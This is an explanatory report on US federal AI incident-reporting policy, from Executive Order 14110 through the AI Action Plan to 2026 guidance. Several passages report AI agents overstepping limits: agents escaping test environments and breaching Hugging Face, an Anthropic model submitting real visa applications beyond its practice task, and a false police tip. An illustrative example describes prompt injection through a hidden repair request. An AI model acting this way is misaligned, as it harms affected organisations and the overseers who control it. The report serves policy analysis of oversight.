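# US federal approaches to AI incident reporting from Executive Order 14110 to the AI Action Plan

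## What an AI incident report is and who could be asked to make one

Since 2023 the United States government has tried two main ways of learning about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). They differ on who must report to the federal government when an AI system fails or somebody misuses it, and on what they must report. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which required companies training the most powerful models to report on their training, security and safety tests, whether or not anything had gone wrong. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Six months later his administration published the AI Action Plan, which concentrates on building the capacity to respond when AI fails and doesn't require anyone to report.

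In 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and got into other companies' systems. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the policy institute GovAI, points out that the public learned of these events only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies still decide what to report, when and how.

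### Developers, deployers and users

Suppose a town's electricity utility buys an AI agent, a system that can take actions with software tools as well as answer questions. The agent reads fault reports, schedules repairs and can open or close switches on the local network. The company that trained the underlying model is the developer. The utility is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations or services. Hospitals, banks and government agencies can also be deployers. Users are the people who use an AI system that a developer or deployer provides, in this case the engineers who instruct the agent from the control room and any customers who ask it about their bills.

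Federal policy addresses situations close to this example. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs officials to help operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. The operators it names include local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks.

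Each party knows different things about the agent. The developer knows how it trained the model and how the model behaved in tests. The utility knows which switches the agent could operate and what happened on the network when it operated them. An engineer at the console may be the only person who saw an odd message a minute before the outage. Either company could hold the log of the agent's actions, depending on whose computers the agent runs on.

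One company can be both developer and deployer, as when it trains a model and uses it to run its own customer service. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an episode in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was in a similar position. Anthropic had assigned a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model went to the State Department's public website and submitted the real form instead. It did this repeatedly in May and August 2026, submitting 20 incomplete visa applications in total. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

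Anthropic was still testing the model and had not yet deployed it. But it both trained and ran the agent, so it could see the whole event, and it reported the episode to the government itself. The utility's developer might not learn of a failure unless the utility told it.

Federal officials have not settled how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department body that writes voluntary technical guidance, held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its November bulletin on the results, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists these responsibilities among the matters that still need clarifying. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.

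### Model disclosures, incident reports and vulnerability reports

A model disclosure is a report about a model's training, security or test results, due whether or not anything has gone wrong. Biden's order required these reports. A disclosure might cover how the developer protects the model's weights, the numbers produced in training that determine how the model behaves. In the utility's case, only the developer would have to make the disclosure, perhaps before the utility had heard of the product.

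An AI incident is an event in which someone attacks an AI system, or in which the system's use or malfunction causes harm. An incident report describes a particular event after it happens. If a utility's AI agent misreads a sensor and cuts the power to a street, the report would give the time, the agent's command, the number of homes that lost power and the steps engineers took to restore it. The developer's earlier test results might help explain the failure, but the government could not learn from them that it had occurred. The utility's report would reveal little about how well the developer guards its model against theft.

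Now suppose an engineer spots the command and cancels it before anyone loses power. This is a near-miss, an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A reporting scheme that covers only incidents would miss it, even though the agent has the same fault.

A vulnerability report describes a weakness that someone could exploit, even if no one has. A contractor might discover, months before any attacker, that the utility's agent obeys any instruction it finds in a scanned document. At the May workshop, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body of AI developers, presented slides that separate vulnerability reports from incident reporting. FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) places vulnerabilities under information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions among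 developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Its examples include jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Incident reporting runs one way, from a company to a designated authority, within a set period after the event.

The Forum runs channels for sharing information and takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. It also advised governments not to design sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, presumably because a company worried about triggering them would have a reason not to disclose a flaw.

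The June 2026 order has no provision for incident reports, though two of its measures could be mistaken for incident-reporting systems. It creates a clearinghouse through which government and industry find software vulnerabilities and distribute the patches. It also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to certain models, an arrangement that resembles model disclosure.

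### Attacks on AI, and harm from misuse or malfunction

At the same workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed dividing AI incidents into two categories.

In an **AI cybersecurity incident**, someone attacks the AI system. Examples include model theft and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the system will read. An attacker could do this to the utility by emailing it a false repair request containing hidden instructions for the agent to send out drawings of the network.

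In an **AI-induced incident**, the use or failure of the AI system itself causes harm. Raunak and Cihon's examples of misuse include a state that runs offensive cyber operations through many accounts with one AI provider. Their examples of malfunction include operational failures in high-stakes settings such as critical infrastructure. The utility's power cut is a malfunction of this kind.

The working definition for attacks is broader than the one for misuse and malfunction. It comes from a playbook of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian federal cyber agency, and includes events that only "imminently" jeopardise a system. The definition for misuse and malfunction requires that the AI system caused harm. An attack that the utility stopped at the last moment could therefore count as an incident, while the switching command that the engineer cancelled would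 not. Raunak and Cihon also suggested that the harms in this category might be limited to matters such as national security and public safety. An invented figure on a customer's bill would then be a malfunction but probably not an incident that the guidance covers.

Some events are hard to fit into the scheme. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, listed several roles that AI can play in a cyberattack: it can be the target, a tool for deceiving people, or a way to multiply the attacker's efforts. A criminal who uses AI to write more convincing phishing emails may attack a utility that owns no AI. Nelson placed such deception outside the working definition of an attack on AI, though it might still qualify as misuse.

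The visa applications are harder to place. Nobody attacked the model, nobody was misusing it, and the harm was slight. By November NIST was describing the second category as harms from misuse, malfunction "or unintended actions". Federal guidance from October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), gives a separate definition to events in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. (The NSA is the National Security Agency.)

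An incident's category affects which guidance responders would use. NIST plans to handle attacks by updating its existing cybersecurity guidance, which a utility's security team may already use, and to develop new recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

### Compulsory and voluntary reporting

Reporting is mandatory when the law requires a company to report and the company can be penalized for failing to. It is voluntary when the company can legally stay silent. Reporting the same event can be mandatory in one place and voluntary in another. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California already had a mandatory reporting law, but state officials said the breach did not meet its threshold. GovAI records that OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities. A mandatory scheme therefore covers only incidents that meet its threshold, and companies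 choose whether to report the rest.

In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. Ignoring its demand would therefore not by itself break a law.

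A developer asked for an incident report might still hesitate to refuse. The task force told developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," as quoted in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The administration has also shown that it will intervene against a single company by requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The task force addressed its demand to developers, so a utility would have to check its own sector's existing rules to find out whether it owed anyone a report.

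### What each legal instrument can require

Whether a company must report depends on the legal instrument behind the request. Congress can pass a **statute** that binds private companies directly and sets penalties for those that refuse to comply. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) suggests that Congress could plausibly create an incident-reporting regime for AI. A federal agency can bind companies through a **rule**, but only within the powers Congress has given it. An **executive order** is the president's instruction to federal agencies, and it generally reaches private companies only where Congress has already given the president or an agency some power over them. A **policy plan** does not bind private companies, and neither does NIST's voluntary guidance. The Action Plan consists largely of "recommended policy actions" for agencies, and the policy database that hosts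 AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classes it as applying mainly to government.

These instruments are often combined. Biden could compel reports from developers because his order drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. He also used the order to direct the Commerce Department to propose a rule that would have required cloud computing companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train certain large models. The legal basis for that rule was a separate statute on economic emergencies.

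Executive orders, agency rules and statutes also differ in how long they last. A president can revoke a predecessor's order by signing a new one, and Trump revoked 78 executive actions, including Executive Order 14110, on his first day back in office. An agency normally has to go through a public process to withdraw a finished rule, and only Congress can repeal a statute.

### Timeline

- **30 October 2023.** Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which directs the Commerce Department to compel model disclosures from developers.
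- **20 January 2025.** Trump revokes it through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).
- **23 July 2025.** The Trump administration publishes the AI Action Plan, which recommends that agencies bring AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams.
- **2 June 2026.** Trump signs Executive Order 14409. It invites developers to show the government certain models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and it states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.
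- **October 2026.** Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force early in the month, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). At its first formal meeting the task force puts Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials. The next day, by Hoefer's account, NIST, the NSA and CISA publish their guidance. It sets out ten voluntary practices, and one of them is to notify the government.

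## Executive Order 14110: compulsory reports from developers

Very few companies can afford to train the most powerful AI models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in Biden's order, all of them well-resourced technology firms (Federal Register, 2024). Such companies test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or an attacker break into a network, but outsiders see the results only if the company shares them. This was the basis of the Biden administration's case for making companies report. A government that waits for an incident report learns about a dangerous capability only after somebody has used it, which is too late in the case of a biological weapon.

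Bullock (2024) pointed out in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that leading developers had already promised to share some safety information, but that nobody could enforce those promises. Bullock added that officials need practice to learn which questions to ask and what the answers mean, and that regular reports would give them that practice.

The Commerce Department also made a military argument for the reports. Manufacturers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI in their products, and if they are going to add the most powerful models, the government needs to know that those models work reliably and resist tampering.

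### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or had shown that they intended to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The term covered models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked across many contexts. A model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards to keep users away from these abilities.

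Developers had to report three kinds of information on a continuing basis:

- **Training.** The company had to describe what it was doing or planning to do to train such models, and how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers.
- **Custody of the weights.** It had to report who owned and who held the finished weights, and what physical and digital security protected them. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's permission.
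- **Red-team results.** Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The company had to report how the model performed and what it had done in response. Until NIST wrote guidance on these tests, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using software to influence real or virtual events, and on self-replication.

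The red-team clause required companies to hand over test results but not to run the tests, so a developer that tested little would have had little to report.

The order also required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. This requirement applied whether or not they trained models on the cluster.

Section 4.2 ordered a rule for US cloud companies whose foreign customers train large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The companies would have to report each customer's identity and the existence of the training run, and cut off foreign resellers that refused to pass on the same information. The Commerce Department had proposed such a rule by the end of January 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order*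 (2024).

Biden left the Commerce Secretary to define and update the technical thresholds. The order also set interim thresholds, based on the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs.

| What triggers the duty | Who reports | Interim threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a general model, or intending to | The developer | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Developing a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, or intending to | The developer | More than 10^23 operations in training |
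| Acquiring, building or possessing a cluster | Whoever has the cluster | 10^20 operations a second at full capacity, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second |
| A foreign customer training a large model on US cloud computers (proposed) | The cloud provider | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster of the size above |

At full rate, a cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs don't keep every chip busy, and at 40 per cent of full rate the run would take about 29 days. The cluster would reach the lower threshold for models trained on biological data in 1,000 seconds at full rate, or under 17 minutes. The government could therefore learn from cluster reports who was able to train a reportable model within weeks, even if they had announced no plan to do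 so.

The reporting duties in section 4.2 start when somebody develops or plans a model, has a computing cluster, or rents out computers. None starts because something has gone wrong, and the word "incident" does not appear in the section. An incident might still have shown up in the reports. If a thief had copied a model's weights, the developer's next report on who possessed them would presumably have had to change. If an agent had broken out of a test environment, as several did in 2026, the developer might have included the episode in its red-team results. But no reporting deadline was tied to the date of an incident, and a utility whose agent cut the power to a street would not have had to report it under this section.

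Biden did address incidents elsewhere in the order, through a health-care programme and an advisory board on critical infrastructure whose remit included incident response.

### The survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department first collected the information through a mandatory survey. On 26 January 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls and studies defence industries, sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The survey was meant to give officials a view of some of the most sensitive work inside AI companies, according to *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), the law firm Akin's summary of remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

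By October 2024, companies had notified the Commerce Department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The department named no company and published no results. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to disclose such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the government learned anything new from the reports.

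In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule that would have turned the one-off survey into a regular requirement. Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. The bureau would reply with questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to any follow-up. A company that had filed once and had nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying the bureau.

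In its proposal, the bureau adjusted some of the thresholds. It dropped the condition that a cluster be in a single data centre and raised the minimum link speed to 300 gigabits a second. It left biological models to a separate survey.

The bureau's questions had to cover the three subjects in Biden's order, as well as other information about the models' safety and reliability, or "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security." The bureau presented this fourth subject as part of the order's mandate, although the order lists only three. The fourth subject is the closest the proposal comes to incident reporting. Officials could have used it to ask about a stolen model or an escaped agent, but they could have asked about these without it, because the proposal also allowed questions on unlisted subjects.

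The bureau would probably have learned late that a developer had lost control of an AI agent. Suppose a developer filed its notice on 15 April and lost control of an agent the next day. Its next notice would be due on 15 July. If the bureau sent its questions that same day and happened to ask about such events, the developer would have until 14 August to answer, almost four months after the incident. That timetable is reasonable for tracking an industry but too slow for an emergency response.

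The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed it as still unfinished in November 2024. The Commerce Department appears not to have finalized or formally withdrawn it since then.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Several prominent Republicans argued that Biden had no legal power to demand these reports. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) made the case in detail. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, lets a president give defence orders priority and fund new production capacity. Presidents have used it to expand mining, speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and obtain ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mehra argued that collecting test results from AI developers doesn't produce, stockpile or prioritise anything. Mehra also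 judged that Trump's pandemic order keeping meat-processing plants open had exceeded the statute.

Bullock's reply relies on section 705 of the Act, which lets the president obtain information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer it. The section expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support national defence, which Congress has redefined to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Bullock acknowledges that earlier surveys were mostly one-off assessments, while these reports would continue indefinitely, but the Act does not require a survey to end. The bureau had also assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

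Bullock's reading of the text is more convincing than Mehra's. Part of Mehra's argument treats labelling AI-generated content and reducing bias as purposes of the reporting duty, but those aims come from the order's opening statements of policy. The purpose of Section 4.2 is to ensure that safe and reliable AI is available, including for national defence and critical infrastructure.

Mehra's argument about the Act's history is harder to dismiss, because a law about wartime supply is an awkward basis for permanent safety oversight. The bureau had to explain even its questions about self-replicating models in terms of what the defence industry needed.

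The companies with the most obvious reason to sue showed little interest in doing so. Anthropic asked the bureau to require reports twice a year instead of every quarter and to allow more time for responses. OpenAI asked it to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. According to Bullock, neither company objected to compulsory reporting itself. No court had settled whether the requirement was lawful when Trump revoked the order.

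### Training compute as a measure of risk

The other main objection was to the use of computing thresholds. Omaar (2024) raised it in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Computing power measures what goes into a model and is a poor guide to what the model can do. Two developers can use the same amount of computing power and end up with models of very different ability. Better training methods also let later developers reach a given ability with less computing power. A model trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations could be more dangerous than one trained with slightly more, but its developer would not have had to report it.

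The main argument for counting operations anyway is timing. A developer can estimate the operations in a training run before starting it, but can only discover what the model can do by testing it afterwards, so a government that wants early warning needs a trigger that works in advance. The count is also hard to dispute. The bureau even specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. And the threshold only decided who had to answer questions. Officials would then have had the red-team results to judge the danger.

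Biden's order also partly addressed the weakness of relying on compute thresholds. It set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data a thousand times lower than the general one, and required the Commerce Secretary to update the thresholds regularly.

This is a fair defence of the threshold as a filter for model disclosures. But the bureau acknowledged in September 2024 that the general threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use," so it exempted almost all of them. That mattered less for a scheme concerned with the next generation of models than it would have for one concerned with harm already happening.

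The threshold would be a poor trigger for incident reports because the damage a malfunction does depends heavily on what the deployer has connected the model to. The utility's agent could black out a street even if its model was trained with a small fraction of 10^26 operations.

### The revocation and what survived it

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, along with a list of others. The White House justified the list as a whole by citing diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, and did not mention AI.

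Trump gave reasons specific to AI three days later in Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He called existing AI policies barriers to innovation and wanted AI systems to be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas." The order treated Order 14110 as already revoked and required officials to review all actions agencies had taken under it. Where the law allowed, they had to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the goal of US dominance in AI. Until they finished, agencies were to grant whatever exemptions they could. Trump also ordered revisions to two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and commissioned what became the AI Action Plan.

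A fact sheet issued the same day, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), credits the revocation to the 23 January order, but the texts of the two orders contradict this. It also says Biden placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies that develop and deploy AI. This overstates section 4.2, which imposed no duty on a company merely for deploying AI. The Commerce Department had estimated that the quarterly reports would take 5,000 hours of work a year across all the companies newly covered, or about 333 hours each if there were 15.

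The revocation ended the president's instruction to keep collecting reports from developers and cluster owners, and it left the proposed rule without the order it was meant to carry out. Neither of Trump's orders changed the authority that agencies hold under existing law. A president could therefore order another survey of AI developers under section 705 of the Defense Production Act without a new statute, provided Congress keeps the act in force. A House committee approved a rewrite of the act by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

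The government's voluntary testing agreements with developers also remained in effect because they did not depend on section 4.2. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give NIST's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by NIST. The institute planned to test the models and suggest safety improvements.

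The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to fit the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

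Under these agreements, government evaluators test models themselves, often with safeguards reduced or removed, whereas Section 4.2 of Biden's order entitled officials only to a company's account of its own tests. But the agreements depend on developers' consent and cover only those that have signed. The pre-release review that Trump set up in June 2026 is also voluntary, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). NIST's announcements of the testing agreements mention access to models, joint research and information-sharing, but no duty for developers to report incidents.

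## The AI Action Plan: response capacity without a duty to report

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan assumes that some AI systems will fail. It focuses on how well the government and operators of critical services can respond, and lets companies decide whether to report failures.

### The case for relying on cooperation

Near the start of the plan, which AGORA reproduces, the administration objected to compulsory rules. It argued that the United States would lead in AI only if private companies were free of red tape, and that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime." It called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage."

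The argument covers deployers as well as developers. The administration thought that capable models already existed and that the bottleneck was slow adoption by large organisations. It singled out healthcare, where it attributed slow adoption partly to distrust of the technology, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. A hospital that had to file a federal report each time an AI system malfunctioned would have one more reason to put off buying one.

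The words "at this early stage" also suggest that it was too soon to define what companies must report, as a reporting law has to do. Later events supported this argument. In July 2025 CISA's working definition of an AI incident covered only attacks. NIST did not propose a second category, harm from misuse or malfunction, until almost ten months later. By October 2026 three agencies had added a definition for agents that exceed their instructions, which neither category had clearly covered. A law written in 2025 might well have failed to cover the kind of event that caused alarm in 2026.

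The alternative was to extend federal agencies' existing procedures for handling cyberattacks and the channels that companies in several industries already used to warn one another. AEI's *AI in the Cyber Trenches* describes the plan as calling for agencies and infrastructure operators to add AI scenarios to their existing playbooks, since even the most reliable systems can fail. In an emergency, a security team is more likely to follow a procedure it has practised than a new one written for AI alone.

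These are good reasons to delay settling on a broad definition, but weaker reasons to have no duty to report at all, because a law could have started with clear cases, such as deaths and power outages, and left harder ones for later. The plan's passage on incident response doesn't discuss that option.

### What the plan recommends, and who has to act

The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte noted in its alert *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) that the plan's goals are nonbinding. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page lists incident response last under infrastructure, below the power grid and data centres. The aim is to minimise the impact on critical services and respond quickly if AI systems fail. CyberScoop described the passage as being about cyber incidents that involve AI. That fits most of the recommended actions, but the aim also covers failures not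 caused by an attacker.

The passage recommends three actions. An earlier part of the plan on critical infrastructure cybersecurity recommends three more that affect who learns about AI failures.

| Recommended action | Who leads | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI into the standards, frameworks and equipment of incident response teams | NIST, including CAISI | AI and cybersecurity firms help as partners |
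| Revise CISA's playbooks for responding to incidents and vulnerabilities | No lead named | Nothing; the new requirements fall on agency officials |
| Encourage the sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities | The defence, homeland security and national intelligence departments | Share if they choose |
| Set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) | Homeland Security, with CAISI and the national cyber director's office | Exchange warnings about threats |
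| Issue guidance on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats | Homeland Security | Receive guidance |
| Pass on AI vulnerabilities that federal agencies know about | No lead named | Receive warnings |

The equipment in the first action includes "fly-away kits", portable gear that a response team takes to the scene. A team that arrived at the utility after a power cut would know how to copy a hard disk but might not know how to preserve the agent's instructions, its command log and the exact model version, any of which could have changed by the next day.

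Only the second action in the incident-response passage uses the word "requirements". Under it, an agency's chief information security officer would have to consult the agency's chief AI officer, its senior privacy official and CAISI. If the agency's AI assistant began revealing people's benefit records, they could help establish whether the assistant was faulty or under attack, and whose privacy it had breached. The plan would not require a private hospital with the same problem to consult anyone.

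Companies in energy, finance and transport already have information sharing and analysis centres. AEI expects the AI version to share threat intelligence, vulnerability alerts and advice on limiting harm. A utility that found hidden instructions in a repair request could use the centre to warn other utilities before the attacker reached them, but it would not have to.

The administration wanted AI systems in safety-critical settings to detect changes in their own performance and warn of possible attacks. The utility's engineers might therefore see a warning within minutes, but nothing in the plan would oblige them to pass it on. The plan's introduction also commits the country to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI" (copy published by the Center for a New American Security, CNAS, 2025). Federal agencies would have to rely on voluntary disclosures from companies for much of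 that monitoring.

Outside specialists liked this part of the plan. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered advance planning crucial for the government to cope with an AI emergency. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had earlier called for a government "nervous system" for AI threats. He told IAPS that he looked forward to seeing the plan's "incident visibility and response infrastructure" in place. The plan contains much more on response than on visibility.

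### What agencies have delivered

NIST began with its workshop on 14 May 2026, inviting developers, incident responders and critical infrastructure operators. It planned to use the results to update its guidelines and write new ones. Speakers on attacks included staff from Amazon Web Services and the security firm CrowdStrike. A separate session covered misuse and malfunction, and a panel discussed who is responsible for responding when AI agents are involved.

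Raunak and Cihon asked the participants whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents differed from those it already covered. They proposed starting with two workstreams, one to update NIST's cyber guidance for attacks on AI and the other to develop the new recommendations on misuse and malfunction.

NIST's report on the workshop, published in November, more than 15 months after the plan, still listed the cyber update as future work. NIST was also exploring new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents.

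The AI-ISAC has also moved slowly. Nick Andersen of CISA told reporters that a draft memo on setting it up was "working its way through" the agencies and that officials were considering several options, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He said the government wanted to get the design right so that industry would not feel the need to create a rival group.

Companies can already report attacks on their AI systems to CISA. Six days before Biden left office, the agency published a playbook that explains how its industry partners can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, how that information is protected and what the agency will do with it (CISA, 2025). The plan calls for revising separate response playbooks but sets no deadline.

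Trump's June 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, added the voluntary pre-release review and the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse resembles the sharing of vulnerability information that the plan recommended, but it covers flaws in software generally, while the plan addressed flaws in AI systems. The review lets officials examine a model before its release, and so before any deployer has connected it to anything.

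### What the October 2026 guidance asks companies to report

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is much more specific about reporting than the plan. CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), produced NIST's part. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, though it may also apply to deployers.

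It is built around the **control incident**, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the rules or safeguards its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The rules can be implicit. An incident counts whether it happens during development, testing or use, even if it affects nobody outside the company. Examples include an agent moving physical equipment, contacting outsiders or making payments without authorisation.

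An instruction from an attacker still counts as an instruction. If the utility's agent sends out drawings of the network because a criminal emailed it a false repair request, the utility has had a cybersecurity incident. If nobody tampers with the agent and it operates a switch that the utility had told it to leave alone, that is a control incident, even if nobody loses power. If an engineer blocks the command in time, it is probably a **control near-miss**.

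If the agent misreads a sensor and cuts the power using a switch it was allowed to operate, this is probably not a control incident, because the agent made a bad mistake within its task but did not break any of the utility's controls. The guidance therefore leaves out many of the ordinary malfunctions most likely to hurt a deployer's customers. Those are left to NIST's second workstream.

NSA's press release announcing the guidance blurs the definition by describing control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). A developer relying on the press release might not count it as a control incident if an agent got past a safeguard inside a sealed test environment, although the guidance would.

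The last three of the ten practices cover reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Under other practices, organisations should prepare by deciding in advance what counts as an incident and how to score its severity, rehearsing their reporting, and opening a channel for outsiders to report problems to them. The agencies have deferred further work on severity scores, so two developers could rate the same escape differently.

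Under the guidance, companies can share near-misses as well as incidents with all three agencies. Hoefer explains that near-misses are useful because they can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, not just what failed once in an accident. The guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and a written account afterwards. A report based on these would give officials much more information than an email saying that an agent had misbehaved.

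### Anthropic's disclosures and the task force's demand

Anthropic's disclosures in October 2026 tested the voluntary approach in practice. The 20 visa applications fit the new definition well, since Anthropic had confined the task to a practice form and no attacker was involved. Anthropic disclosed them publicly about five months after the first, although it had no federal duty to report them.

In another episode, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the department heard about it in early October. The police criticised what they called a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it.

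Most of that delay came before Anthropic detected the tip, which took seven to 13 weeks, depending on the day in July. The police found out no more than about two weeks later. A deadline that started when the company discovered the problem could have shortened only the second period. The length of the first depended on how closely Anthropic was monitoring its model and whether the police had any way to tell that the tip came from an AI system.

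The Super Intelligence Force responded to the visa episode by demanding that developers disclose incidents "immediately" and move quickly to repair any harm. The government had not yet worked out a process for receiving the reports. "Immediately" could mean when the agent acts, when the company notices, or when the company understands what happened. In the police case, the company noticed months after the agent acted.

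The demand also covers more than the guidance does. According to Hoefer, the task force is concerned with breaches, hacks and jailbreaks as well as agents that exceed their instructions. A user who jailbreaks a model has not caused a control incident, because the model was following an instruction, but the developer might still have to report it to the task force.

No statute backs the demand, so it rests on political pressure. Emil Michael, who is designing the process, will have to decide what developers report and to whom. Stan reported that the task force started work with a 120-day deadline, which would fall in February 2027.

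Although the administration had warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy, it was now telling developers what they "must" do. It had kept the legal framework voluntary but evidently no longer thought developers should decide for themselves whether an incident was worth reporting.

### What happens if companies stay silent

GovAI argues that current reporting regimes do not reliably get incidents reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety across the industry. Some companies investigated incidents voluntarily in 2026, including after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. Those investigations produced concrete lessons but were limited in scope and left important questions unanswered.

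The main worry about voluntary reporting is that nobody can count the incidents companies kept quiet. Anthropic was candid, but other companies may not be. Supporters of the voluntary approach can reply that compulsory schemes had gaps too. California's reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face breach, and the European Union's rules do not require an independent outside investigation. These gaps are a fair objection to badly drafted mandates, but they don't resolve the worry about unreported incidents.

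States could fill some of the gap, but the plan may discourage them. It recommends that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award certain federal funds, while promising not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. States considering a reporting law could not be sure whether it would affect their funding because, as Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports told CyberScoop, it was unclear which laws would count as burdensome.

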